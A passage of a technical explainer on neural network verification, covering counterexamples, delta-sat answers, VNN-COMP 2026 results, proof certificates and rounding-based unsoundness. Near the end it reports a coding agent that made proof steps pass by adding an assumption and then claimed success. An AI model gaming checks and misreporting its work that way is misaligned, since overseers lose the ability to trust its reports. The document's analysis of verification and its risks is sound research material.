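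The VNN-COMP organisers also use only the inputs from each counterexample and calculate the network's outputs themselves. Tools were supposed to submit the outputs too, but the organisers ignore them because some were missing and others differed from what ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running ONNX files, calculated.

### Spurious counterexamples

If the network's real output satisfies the constraint, the counterexample is *spurious*. Relaxations are a common cause, because they allow neuron values that the network can't produce. For instance, the relaxed running example allowed y = 1 at (0.5, 0.5), where the network outputs 0.

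A spurious counterexample shows where the relaxation is too loose, but not that the constraint holds, since there may be a real violation elsewhere. Solvers can use this information in a loop called *abstraction refinement*. Li, Song and Li (2026) build such a loop into α,β-CROWN in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*. The solver first calculates a linear bound on the output. If the bound rules out a violation, this part of the search is finished. Otherwise, the solver runs the real network on the input where the bound is worst. A real violation ends the search. If the input is spurious, the solver splits a ReLU and repeats the process on both halves.

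Finding the worst input for a linear bound takes almost no time. For each input variable, the solver picks the upper end of its range if raising the variable makes the bound worse, and the lower end otherwise. In the running example, the triangle relaxation gives y ≤ 1 whatever the inputs are, so raising an input makes no difference and the solver picks (0, 0). The network outputs 0 there, so this candidate is spurious. The solver then splits on the first ReLU. In the active half, y = x1 − x2, which is largest when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. The network outputs 1 at (1, 0), so this is a real counterexample.

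The spurious input also helps to choose which ReLU to split next. Li and colleagues give an example with two ReLUs that affect the output equally. The input to ReLU A ranges from −2 to 18, and the input to ReLU B from −4 to 4. At the spurious counterexample, A's input is 8 and B's is 0. The top line of the triangle allows A to output 9 when the real value is 8, and B to output 2 when the real value is 0. B's error is twice A's, so the solver should split B, although a rule based on the widest input range would choose A.

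Other verifiers replace the network with a smaller one that over-approximates it, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes. A proof for the smaller network carries over to the original, but a counterexample may not. If the counterexample is spurious, the verifier enlarges the smaller network to make it more precise and tries again.

### Delta-sat answers

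dReal, an SMT solver that handles curved functions such as sine and the exponential, never answers plain *sat*. It answers *unsat* or *δ-sat*, where δ is a small tolerance that the user chooses. (This δ has nothing to do with the δ that measured changes to an input in robustness constraints.)

*δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) defines these answers using a version of the formula loosened by δ. An equation f = 0 becomes |f| ≤ δ, and an inequality such as y ≥ 1.2 becomes y ≥ 1.2 − δ. *Unsat* still means the original formula has no solution. *δ-sat* means the loosened formula has a solution, but the original may or may not have one.

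They accept this weaker answer because no algorithm can decide every formula that contains a sine. If all the variables are bounded, however, an algorithm can always give one of these two answers correctly. Sometimes both are correct, and the solver may return either.

When a constraint holds with no margin, a solver of this kind may still return *δ-sat*, however small the user makes δ. In the running example, the query y > 1 is unsatisfiable, but its loosened version is satisfiable for every δ above 0 because the output reaches 1 at (1, 0).

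The way the user writes the query also matters, because each equation gets its own tolerance. At (1, 0), b1 can reach 1 + δ and h1 can reach 1 + 2δ. h2 can reach δ, and the equation for y adds another δ, so y can reach 1 + 4δ. In a deeper network, large weights would multiply these errors from layer to layer. Writing the whole network as one nested expression avoids this, since only the final comparison gets a tolerance.

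Gao and colleagues argue that *δ-sat* is a useful warning, because a system that a tiny perturbation would make unsafe can hardly count as safe. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) treat it as inconclusive. They check mathematical certificates of stability and safety, and when dReal returns *δ-sat*, they pass the unchanged statement to Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Treating *δ-sat* as inconclusive is safer when there is no other evidence. But a neural network can also be tested quickly by running it on the returned input. If the output clearly breaks the constraint, the violation is real; otherwise, the query is still undecided.

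### Rounding and the competition's rule

Solvers often reason about exact real numbers, but the network runs with rounded ones. For example, the 32-bit floating-point number nearest to 0.1 is slightly larger than 0.1, so an input at an upper bound of 0.1 can end up just outside the region when the computer stores it.

The same counterexample can also give different outputs on different hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that this made a violation found during the search disappear when the organisers checked it. They published two sets of results, one of which allowed a tolerance of 0.000001.

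The drawback of allowing a tolerance on the constraints is that it changes the query. In the running example, y ≥ 1.00005 is unsatisfiable because the output never exceeds 1 on the input region. If we relax the limit by 0.0001, the query becomes y ≥ 0.99995, and (1, 0) satisfies it. Relaxing the input region by 0.0001 also makes the original query satisfiable, because the output at (1.0001, 0) is 1.0001. One tool could then prove the constraint while another reported a counterexample that relies on the tolerance, and the judges would have to accept both answers.

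Ladner and colleagues describe the rule that the 2026 competition adopted to prevent this. The submitted input must meet the specification exactly, with no tolerance. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, and the result depends on the output:

- If the output meets the specification exactly, the counterexample is correct. It earns the full ten points, and any tool that answered *unsat* receives a penalty.
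- If the output meets the specification only within 0.0001, the counterexample still earns ten points, but it can't be used against a tool that answered *unsat*.

For the query y ≥ 1.00005, the organisers would reject the input (1.0001, 0) because it lies outside the square. The input (1, 0) gives an output 0.00005 below the limit but would still earn ten points, as would a correct *unsat* from another tool. The rule tolerates small rounding differences, so a tool can sometimes earn points for a wrong answer. In very close cases, the result can still depend on the software, since the reference run also rounds its numbers.

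Outside a competition, the user can avoid most of these cases by asking for a clear violation. For the limit of 0.6, the query could be y ≥ 0.61, so that a rounding error far below 0.01 can't make a real violation look like a pass. If this query is unsatisfiable, the output always stays below 0.61, which is a slightly weaker result than the user wanted to prove.

### Attack first, prove later

Before attempting a proof, many tools look for a violation without a solver, using methods that take less computation. The usual method is a *gradient attack*, most often projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from an input in the region and calculates how a slight change in each input variable would change the output. It then takes a small step in the direction that brings the output closest to a violation, moves the input back into the region if the step took it outside, and repeats.

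In the running example, suppose the attack starts at (0.6, 0.4), where y = 0.2. Raising x1 and lowering x2 both raise y. With steps of 0.1, the attack moves to (0.7, 0.3) and then to (0.8, 0.2), where y is exactly 0.6. The next step reaches (0.9, 0.1), where y = 0.8 breaks the limit. But if the attack starts at (0.5, 0.5), both ReLUs receive 0. Most software treats the slope of a ReLU at 0 as 0, so the attack has no direction to move in and stays where it is.

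SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant in VNN-COMP 2026, shows how many violations a PGD attack can find. It runs the attack first, then tries to prove the constraint with linear bounds, and gives up if neither works. In the regular track it found 1,007 violations, compared with 1,182 for the winner, α,β-CROWN, even though it entered fewer benchmarks. It produced only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN.

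The first comparison slightly overstates SuperSimple's performance, because 662 of the violations each tool found come from a single benchmark on text classifiers. On the other benchmarks, SuperSimple found 345 violations and α,β-CROWN found 520. In a benchmark built to hide violations from such attacks, SuperSimple found none and α,β-CROWN found 45.

Other tools sample inputs. NNV runs the network on a fixed number of inputs and uses proof methods only if none of the outputs violates the constraint. SobolBox spreads its samples evenly over the region and then searches around the inputs with the most extreme outputs. If all the outputs it finds satisfy the constraint, it can answer *unsat*. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", because the highest output found may not be the highest possible. In the 2026 competition, SobolBox received penalties for two answers on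 a benchmark of image-generating networks.

Like any other test, an attack that finds no counterexample doesn't guarantee that none exists. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a method that splits the query into subproblems as usual, but first explores those that seem most likely to contain a counterexample. If there is none, the method still finishes with a proof that the constraint holds.

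### One violation or many?

A single counterexample refutes the statement that every input in the region meets the constraint. No number of passing tests can restore that statement.

A counterexample shows little about how common violations are. In the running example, (1, 0) is a counterexample to both "y is at most 0.6" and "y is at most 0.99". The first constraint fails on 16% of the square and the second on only 0.01%, but the solver could return the same point for both.

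Solvers stop at the first violation they find, so a counterexample is not necessarily the worst case. The point (0.7, 0) gives an output of 0.7, although the output can reach 1. To find out how bad violations can get, the user has to repeat the query with higher output limits. Counterexamples may also be atypical, because the simplex method tends to push variables against their bounds, so the points it finds often lie at the edge of the region.

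The input may also be one that never occurs in practice. The solver treats all points in the region alike, including images with implausible noise or combinations of speed and position that no aircraft would reach. If such inputs don't matter, the user can add constraints to exclude them and run the query again.

The counterexample doesn't show what caused the violation either. The fault may lie in the training data, in the training itself or, as the harmless violations in the aircraft networks suggested, in the constraint.

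Finding the whole set of violating inputs shows how common violations are. In the running example, the inputs that violate "y is at most 0.6" form two triangles, one for each ReLU that can be active. If the first ReLU is active, then y = x1 − x2, and the violations fill the triangle with corners (0.6, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 0.4). The other triangle is its mirror image. Each has an area of 0.08, so together they give the 16%.

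NNV can calculate and draw this set exactly for some networks. In general, each combination of active and inactive ReLUs can contribute its own piece, so the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) notes that computing the set exactly is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an NP-complete problem. An ordinary query only has to find one solution.

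Several methods compute only an approximation. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) estimates the proportion of inputs that satisfy a specification. The method works on convolutional networks, including cases where a sticker or a change in lighting obscures part of an image.

*Out of the Shadows* (2025) describes a method that shrinks the input region while keeping every violating input inside it. We can do this with boxes in the half of the running example where the first ReLU is active. A violation of "y is at most 0.6" needs x1 − x2 > 0.6, so x1 must be above 0.6 and x2 below 0.4. The remaining box covers 16% of the square, and violations fill half of it. If the region shrinks to nothing, there are no violations, so the constraint holds.

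### Retraining on counterexamples

Developers can also add counterexamples to the training data and retrain the network to behave correctly on them. Retraining changes the weights, so the solver has to check the network again, and it may find another counterexample. This loop is called *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis* (CEGIS), in which a learner proposes a network and a verifier either accepts it or returns an input on which it fails.

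Suppose we want the running example to satisfy "y is at most 0.6", and the solver returns (1, 0). Only the first ReLU is active there. Training on this point might lower the weight from h1 to y from 1 to 0.6, but it gives no reason to change the weights of the second ReLU, whose output is 0. The next query is also satisfiable, at (0, 1), where y is still 1. After a second round of training lowers the second ReLU's output weight to 0.6, the query is unsatisfiable. The network now outputs 0.6 times the distance between its inputs, so it has lost accuracy on inputs where it already met the constraint.

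CEGIS is popular for *neural certificates*, which are networks trained to show that a control system is stable or safe. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) says that the loop works surprisingly well on many such problems, despite the odd pairing of an imprecise learner with a formal verifier. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), however, says that training a network that is easy to verify is still difficult with counterexamples alone. It recommends *certified training*, which includes the verifier's bounds in the training objective. This lowers the worst output that the bounds allow over a whole region, as well as the output at single points.

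In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) also try to go beyond single points. Their networks mark some states of a control system as safe by giving them a value of 0 or less. Each marked state must satisfy the safety limits, and the system's next state must also be marked, so the system never leaves the safe region. A counterexample is a marked state that breaks one of these conditions.

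In the older baseline method, a PGD attack finds counterexamples and training corrects the network on them. When the attack stops finding any, a mixed-integer solver checks the whole state space. It either certifies the network or returns a counterexample that the attack missed, and training resumes. Each attack explores only a small neighbourhood, so it may stop finding counterexamples while some remain, triggering a computationally intensive check that is bound to fail.

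Clement and colleagues replace the attack with a search for whole regions of violations. They sample states, label each one as a violation or not, and train a set of decision trees to find boxes in the state space that probably contain violations. They draw states from those boxes, discard any that aren't real violations, and train on the rest. The boxes only guide the training, and the solver still produces the final certificate.

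The results below are averages over three random starting points. Each percentage is the share of truly safe states that the certified region covers, estimated by simulating 100,000 sampled states.

| System | PGD attack | Region search |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 96.9%, 219 s | 97.4%, 108 s |
| Unicycle | 94.3%, 5,793 s | 94.6%, 1,287 s |
| Cart with a pole | 45.9%, 8,326 s | 45.0%, 1,970 s |
| Robot arm | 49.0%, 7,955 s | 69.9%, 1,732 s |
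| Small race car | Timed out | 61.6%, 1,729 s |

The region search was faster on every system, and on the robot arm it also certified a much larger region. On the cart with a pole it certified a slightly smaller region, which Clement and colleagues attribute to boxes fitting curved boundaries poorly. The exact speed-ups are uncertain. The older method's times on the robot arm had a standard deviation of 10,340 seconds, more than their average, so one slow run could account for much of the gap.

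A separate test suggests that the choice of counterexamples matters. When Clement and colleagues drew states uniformly from the whole space and kept the violations, training on the robot arm produced no certified network within 5,000 rounds, whereas training with the region search produced one in about 2,130. These networks were small, with two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs each. The region search also did better on the pendulum when the layers were twice as wide.

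Counterexamples can also guide a language model that isn't being trained. In the system that Cao and colleagues built, a language model proposes a certificate as a formula, and SMT solvers look for states that violate the certificate's conditions. Any counterexample goes back to the language model, which proposes a new formula. The system verified certificates for 81 of 105 problems (77%), compared with 60% when the language model had one attempt and no feedback. Counterexamples were only part of the feedback, which also included reports of failed proofs.

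## How can an unsatisfiable answer be checked?

To check a satisfiable answer, you run the network once on the input that the solver returned. An unsatisfiable answer covers infinitely many inputs, so you can't check it by running the network. Unless the verifier also supplies a proof, you have to trust its code. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) points out that verifiers can have 20,000 or more lines of code, and that researchers have repeatedly reported bugs that make verifiers classify unsafe networks as safe.

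### How often are verifiers wrong?

The regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 queries, and eight of the thirteen tools received penalties on it. Ladner and colleagues count the answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample:

| Tool | Penalties | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on text classifiers, the rest on 16 other benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on text classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
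| nnenum | 58 | 54 on text classifiers, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distorted digit images, 3 on the aircraft networks |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These counts include both false proofs and bad counterexamples. False proofs are more dangerous, because a bad counterexample is easy to catch by running the network. The competition accepted none of Agate's counterexamples, which is consistent with the late bug its developer reported.

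The single penalty for α,β-CROWN was also for a bad counterexample. An *unsat* answer gets a penalty only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, and the results would then list the query as violated. They list this one as undecided, so α,β-CROWN must have reported a violation without a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT's eight penalties on SoundnessBench could be for wrong *unsat* answers or for bad counterexamples. Other tools found real violations on all eight queries, but the published results don't include NeuralSAT's answers.

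Under the same rule, the counts can miss false proofs. On a benchmark of 200 queries about vision transformers, ACT reported a proof for every query, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. No tool found a violation, so ACT received full points. On another image benchmark, ACT proved only 35 constraints, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. ACT may have an unusually good method for vision transformers, or some of its proofs may be false. The transformer benchmark's designers had removed the images for which an attack found a violation, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

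### Benchmarks with known answers

Testing a verifier on queries with known answers can expose false proofs. SoundnessBench provides such queries by hiding counterexamples where standard attacks such as PGD are unlikely to find them. A verifier that attacks first, finds nothing and then wrongly reports that the constraint holds will fail this test.

The 2026 version had 60 queries about two small image-style networks. α,β-CROWN found 45 violations, Vibecheck found 39, and no other tool found more than 14. Each violation took α,β-CROWN at least 20 seconds to find, while its proofs typically took less than one second. CORA proved 14 constraints and left the other 46 queries undecided. It found no violations, but none of its answers were false. α,β-CROWN's developers designed the benchmark, which may have helped their tool.

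The known answers in SAT ReLU come from logic formulas. Its designer generated 100 random 3-SAT formulas, 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable, and used gadgets like those in the NP-completeness proof to translate them into networks. A formula with v variables and c conditions becomes a network with v inputs, one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLUs and two outputs. The first output reaches 1 only if all the conditions hold. The second becomes positive if any input is not 0 or 1, and the query forbids a positive value there.

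Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, decided all 100 queries correctly. SuperSimple received 14 penalties and CORA received one, all on satisfiable formulas. Some of these penalties may have come from attacks that stopped close to 0 or 1 without reaching it, which would make the counterexample invalid.

In 2026 the organisers still settled disagreements by asking for a counterexample, even on benchmarks with known answers. They plan to explore using those answers instead. That would catch more false proofs, but like any testing, it can't guarantee that the next answer is correct.

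### A certificate for one case

A *proof certificate* is a record of why a query has no solution. A small separate program, the *proof checker*, can confirm this record, which supports that particular *unsat* answer even if the verifier has bugs. Marabou's certificates are trees that mirror the solver's case splits. Each branching point is a split on one ReLU, and each leaf is a case in which the linear constraints contradict each other.

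In the running example, the query y > 1.5 needs one split, on the first ReLU. In the leaf where the first ReLU is active and the second is inactive, y = x1 − x2 is at most 1, which contradicts the query. The certificate records this argument as a list of multipliers, one for each equation in the query.

As before, a1 and a2 stand for the differences h1 − b1 and h2 − b2. With everything moved to the left-hand side, the equations and their multipliers are:

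| Equation | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| x1 − x2 − b1 = 0 | 1 |
| x2 − x1 − b2 = 0 | 0 |
| h1 + h2 − y = 0 | 1 |
| h1 − b1 − a1 = 0 | −1 |
| h2 − b2 − a2 = 0 | 0 |

The checker multiplies each equation by its number and adds the results. Most of the hidden variables cancel, which leaves:

*x1 − x2 + h2 + a1 − y = 0*

It then computes an upper bound on the left-hand side. In this leaf, x1 is at most 1 and x2 is at least 0. Because the second ReLU is inactive, h2 is at most 0, and because the first is active, a1 is at most 0. The query requires y > 1.5, so y is at least 1.5. The left-hand side is therefore at most 1 − 0 + 0 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5, so it can't equal 0, and the leaf has no solution.

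The list (1, 0, 1, −1, 0) is a *Farkas vector*. According to the Farkas lemma, a set of linear equations and bounds is contradictory exactly when such a vector exists. Every contradictory leaf therefore has one, and the solver can construct it while running the simplex method.

The check doesn't depend on how the solver found the vector. If a bug changed the −1 to 0, the sum would be x1 − x2 − b1 + h1 + h2 − y. In this leaf b1 is at least 0 and h1 is at most 1, so the sum could be as large as 0.5. That doesn't rule out 0, so the checker would reject the certificate. A rejection doesn't mean the constraint fails, because a different vector might still prove it.

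### Bounds that depend on a ReLU

The leaf above used the bound h2 ≤ 0, but the solver split only on the first ReLU. It determined the state of the second by bound tightening, so the certificate has to justify that step too.

Part of the justification is linear. Adding the first two equations gives −b1 − b2 = 0. Since b1 is at least 0 in this half of the split, b2 is at most 0. Getting from b2 ≤ 0 to h2 ≤ 0 is different, because it depends on the bend in the ReLU, which the linear equations don't describe. They allow the following values, for example:

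*x1 = 1, x2 = 0.5, b1 = 0.5, b2 = −0.5, h1 = 0.5, h2 = 1, a1 = 0, a2 = 1.5, y = 1.5*

These values satisfy all five equations, although a real ReLU with input −0.5 outputs 0. No Farkas vector can rule them out without the bound on h2.

The certificate therefore records a *bound-tightening lemma* with two parts. The first is the vector (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), which proves b2 ≤ 0. The second is the fixed rule that a ReLU with an input of at most 0 has an output of at most 0. Other rules cover other deductions. In an example from Isac and colleagues, a ReLU's input is at most 7 and its output is at most 5. The solver can lower the input's upper bound to 5, because an input above 5 would give an output above 5.

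The other half of the split is symmetric, with b2 at least 0, a second lemma that gives a2 ≤ 0, and the leaf vector (0, 1, 1, 0, −1). The certificate consists of one split, two lemmas and two leaf vectors. The checker also confirms that the split covers both b1 ≥ 0 and b1 ≤ 0, since a missing branch could contain a violation.

### How much do certificates cost?

Marabou's first certificates, in 2022, added an average of 5.7% to the solving time on the aircraft networks. Checking a certificate was usually much faster than solving the query. The main problem was the certificates' size, because large certificates use up memory and slow down the checker. Marabou stored each lemma as soon as it derived it, in case the proof needed it later, and a long search produces many lemmas. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* adds that a verifier may have to turn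 off some of its optimisations because the certificate format can't express them.

In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac and colleagues remove the lemmas a proof doesn't need. Whenever the solver closes a leaf, their method traces each bound that the leaf's vector uses back to the split or lemma that produced it. It then does the same for those lemmas, and deletes any lemma it never reaches. In the leaf above, the bound on a1 comes from the split and the bound on h2 comes from a lemma, so the method keeps that lemma.

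A further step removes lemmas that the vector uses but does not need. Suppose the query in the running example were y ≥ 2.5. Even with the older, weaker bound h2 ≤ 1, the left-hand side would be at most 1 − 0 + 1 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5, so the contradiction would still hold and the lemma could be removed.

On average, the best version of this method made certificates 37% to 82% smaller, depending on the benchmark, and cut checking time by 30% to 88%. It added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time, but on some benchmarks the verifier became slightly faster, possibly because the new version also used more efficient data structures.

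Verifiers that replace the network with a smaller over-approximation can also produce shorter certificates. Such a certificate needs a proof that the smaller network has no violation and a proof that it over-approximates the original. For example, if the constraint is "y is at most 2.5", the running example can be replaced with y′ = x1 + x2, which has no ReLUs. On the square, y′ is at most 2, and y never exceeds y′ because the distance between two non-negative numbers is never more than their sum. In 2025 this approach was still work in progress.

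The fastest verifiers are the hardest to equip with detailed certificates, because they rely on relaxations and on bounds that they push through whole layers at once. Isac and colleagues measured this trade-off by comparing PICID with NeuralSAT, which also produces certificates, on 180 queries about the aircraft networks. They ran these versions with a limit of 90 minutes per query:

| | PICID | NeuralSAT |
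|---|---|---|
| *Unsat* answers | 95 | 135 |
| Average solving time for these | 631 s | 76 s |
| Certificates that passed the check | 94 | 58 |
| Average checking time | 503 s | 2,816 s |

NeuralSAT solved more queries, and much faster. However, 55 of its 135 *unsat* answers came without a certificate, and the checker ran out of time or memory on another 22. Its certificates are compact because they leave out many details, which the checker must recompute with a mixed-integer solver. That solver uses rounded arithmetic, so the check is open to some of the same errors as the original search.

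PICID's developers ran this comparison, and technical problems kept them from generating NeuralSAT certificates for their other three benchmarks. NeuralSAT might have done better in a test run by its own developers.

### When a certificate fails

PICID writes its certificates in Alethe, a standard format for SMT proofs, so an independent program called Carcara can check them. Each leaf of the running example becomes a short logical statement. The leaf we worked through shows that the first ReLU isn't active, and the other leaf shows that it isn't inactive. The last line of the proof combines the two statements into a contradiction.

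Before writing a Farkas vector, PICID checks whether the vector produces a contradiction. If rounding errors prevent the contradiction, PICID writes a *hole*, which marks the step as unproven. A user can then pass that one case to a slower, more precise solver.

Without parallel processing, PICID gave 558 *unsat* answers across the four benchmarks. It produced 504 certificates, of which 500 passed, two had holes and two were invalid. The other 54 answers had no certificate because PICID found the contradiction while simplifying the query, a stage its certificates don't cover. The developers correctly report that over 99% of the certificates were valid, but only about 90% of the *unsat* answers had a valid certificate.

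On one query about a control system, Marabou found a violation but PICID answered *unsat*. PICID's certificate for that answer had gaps that showed which parts of the search could have contained the mistake. Without a certificate, a user who ran only PICID would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

A certificate that passes proves that the simplified list of equations and bounds has no solution, but not that this list matches the network file and the user's constraint. A query with an empty input region, a value of M that is too small or a missing negation can still have a valid certificate, so the extra queries that catch those mistakes are still necessary. A certificate also doesn't account for the rounding that happens when the real network runs.

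### Who checks the checker?

A certificate lets us trust a checker instead of the verifier, and the checker is much simpler. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* describes proving a whole verifier correct as commonly intractable, whereas a checker may be small enough to verify.

Marabou's original checker was part of Marabou. It was written in C++ and used rounded arithmetic, so it could share some of the verifier's faults. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) wrote a replacement in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. Their checker uses exact arithmetic, and they could prove in Imandra that it is correct. However, it is slow. According to Isac and colleagues, it doesn't support some basic optimisations that verifiers use, which limits it to small networks.

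Carcara is a compromise. Nobody has formally verified it, but it uses exact arithmetic, has far less code than PICID and also works with other SMT solvers. Other programs can translate Alethe certificates into Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant whose small core program checks every step. The Rocq-NN-Roll prover (2026) is a neural network verifier that has itself been formally verified, so it needs no separate checker, but it can handle only networks with a few neurons.

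Proof checkers need checking too, as shown by general-purpose solvers, where certificates have been in use for longer. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write verified checkers for several kinds of solver, though not for neural network verifiers. A human reviewed the specifications but none of the generated code or proofs. The project found faults in three existing proof checkers, including drat-trim, which checks proofs from SAT solvers, and in five solvers. Four of the solvers, including Z3, could report *unsat* wrongly. The fifth produced valid proofs of the wrong problem, and simplification creates the same risk in PICID.

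Formal verification can miss a simple error in a checker. To test its own checker, the project deliberately introduced errors into it, and one altered version printed "verified" every time it rejected a certificate. That version still passed formal verification because the proof didn't yet cover the step that reports the result. The project then extended the proof to that step, as Philipp describes.

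### A verifier written by an AI coding tool

The question of whom to trust became more pressing in 2026, when Vibecheck, a verifier created with an AI coding tool, came second in both tracks of the competition. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. It combines established methods, including linear bounds, mixed-integer solving and branch-and-bound on a GPU. Ladner and colleagues report that it decided 3,108 queries in the regular track, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and it doesn't appear in their table of incorrect results.

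Four other tools also had no penalties, but they each decided fewer queries. An older verifier that Wehbe and Bak also worked on, nnenum, had 58 penalties. On this evidence, a verifier written by an AI tool isn't necessarily less reliable than one written by people.

Vibecheck's competition record is limited evidence that its 1,947 *unsat* answers were correct, because the competition could expose a false one only if another tool found a counterexample. On SoundnessBench, a harder test, Vibecheck made no false proofs and left undecided the six known violations that it missed. But the developers had access to the benchmarks before they submitted their tool, and an AI coding tool can rerun the same tests until they pass. Bugs that those tests don't trigger would remain.

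AI coding tools can also find ways to pass a check without doing the work. Philipp cites an industrial report in which a coding agent stopped proof steps from failing by adding an assumption, then reported success. There is no sign that this happened with Vibecheck, but reading the code is a poor safeguard when an AI tool can write it faster than people can review it. A certificate avoids this problem because the checker tests the verifier's answer, regardless of who or what wrote the verifier.

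The competition doesn't yet require certificates for *unsat* answers, although its organisers call this a long-term goal. Producing certificates still makes verification much slower. Vibecheck decided all of the competition's aircraft queries, using a GPU and less than two minutes per query. PICID's parallel version decided 155 of 180, using 16 processor cores and up to 90 minutes per query.

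## Does the answer hold for the network that is deployed?

Most verifiers model the network in exact real arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its calculations, and its outputs depend on the number format, the order of the additions, the software library and the hardware. An *unsat* answer can therefore be correct for the network in exact arithmetic even though the deployed network breaks the constraint.

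### How rounding changes a sum

Single precision, the usual 32-bit format, keeps 24 binary digits of each number. It can store every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but just above that it can store only even ones. So 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, and the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, added from left to right, is 0. In double precision, which keeps 53 digits, the same sum is 1. The order matters too, because 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 is 1 in both formats.

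The running example copes well with rounding. It rounds only when it subtracts one input from the other, and rounding can't turn a difference of at most 1 into anything larger than 1. But suppose we add one more neuron:

- g = ReLU(h1 + h2 + 16,777,218)
- y = g − 16,777,218

In exact arithmetic the constants cancel, so the query y > 1.5 is still unsatisfiable. The exact sum at (1, 0) is 16,777,219, which is halfway between two numbers that single precision can store, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 16,777,220. The network then outputs 2, which breaks the limit of 1.5. At (0.9, 0.1) it outputs 0 instead of 0.8.

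A solver that uses exact arithmetic would not notice, and nor would a proof checker.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* points out that ONNX doesn't specify the order of operations. Processors split long sums into parallel parts, and the runtime (the software that executes the network) may merge layers or switch between convolution algorithms. The same network file can therefore give different outputs on two machines, or in two runs on one machine.

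### Inputs that break a verified network

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) shows that rounding can invalidate proofs about trained image classifiers. Jia and Rinard used MIPVerify, a mixed-integer verifier, on one network for handwritten digits and another for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They dimmed each test image until MIPVerify could only just prove the network robust around it. Then they searched near the allowed variation that came closest to changing the network's decision, where a rounding error might be enough to change it.

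They tried 32 images from each set with five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image inside the supposedly safe region that the network classified differently. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster but less accurate than the others, accounted for 32 of the 82.

MIPVerify could only just prove robustness for these images. CROWN, a predecessor of α,β-CROWN, proved it for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the dimmed ones. CROWN's relaxation is loose enough to leave some margin for rounding errors.

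CROWN was still vulnerable when Jia and Rinard chose the weights themselves. They built a network with a neuron that is barely inactive in exact arithmetic. CROWN proved that the neuron was never active, but rounding activated it in all five implementations, and later layers could magnify the effect. An attacker could use such a network to deceive someone who accepts networks from outsiders based on a proof.

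### Soundness for deployed networks

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A *theoretically sound* verifier proves only constraints that hold for the exact network. A *practically sound* one proves only constraints that hold for the deployed network in its *environment*, which includes the number format, the rounding, the order of operations and anything else that affects the output. If the environment varies from run to run, one input can have several possible outputs, and all of them must meet the constraint.

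Many verifiers use *outward rounding* in their own calculations, rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up so that the exact value stays between them. Szász and colleagues proved that this doesn't guarantee practical soundness. Take the sum 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ in single precision. Adding from left to right requires no rounding, so both bounds are exactly 2. A machine that starts with 2²⁴, adds each 1 separately and then subtracts 2²⁴ loses both ones to rounding and gets 0, which lies outside the bounds.

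Bounds computed in the order in which the machine performs the operations would have included the 0. But that order may not be available to the verifier, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst possible order is NP-hard.

A test of real verifiers used a digit classifier with hidden backdoors. Each backdoor contained a sum like the ones above, and an unexpected result cut the network's accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11%. One type of backdoor was triggered by the precision and three by the order of the additions.

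They ran the order-based networks in eight environments, using either PyTorch or the Flux library, a CPU or a GPU, and batches of one or ten images. Changing only the batch size could change a network's accuracy. With PyTorch on a GPU, the first of these networks had an accuracy of 0.11% on single images and 98.11% on batches of ten.

The eight verifiers were MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. β-CROWN ran in three configurations and the others in one each, for a total of ten configurations. A configuration missed a backdoor if it "proved" the network robust on any of the first 100 test images.

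| Backdoor | Environments that triggered it | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Those with the targeted precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order, easiest to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

No verifier was practically sound. Four configurations detected the second of the order-based backdoors, but Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, for example because wider bounds happened to include the bad output. The hardest backdoor was never triggered in the environments they tried. They argue that a verifier should still detect it, because it is very hard to list every order a complex system might use.

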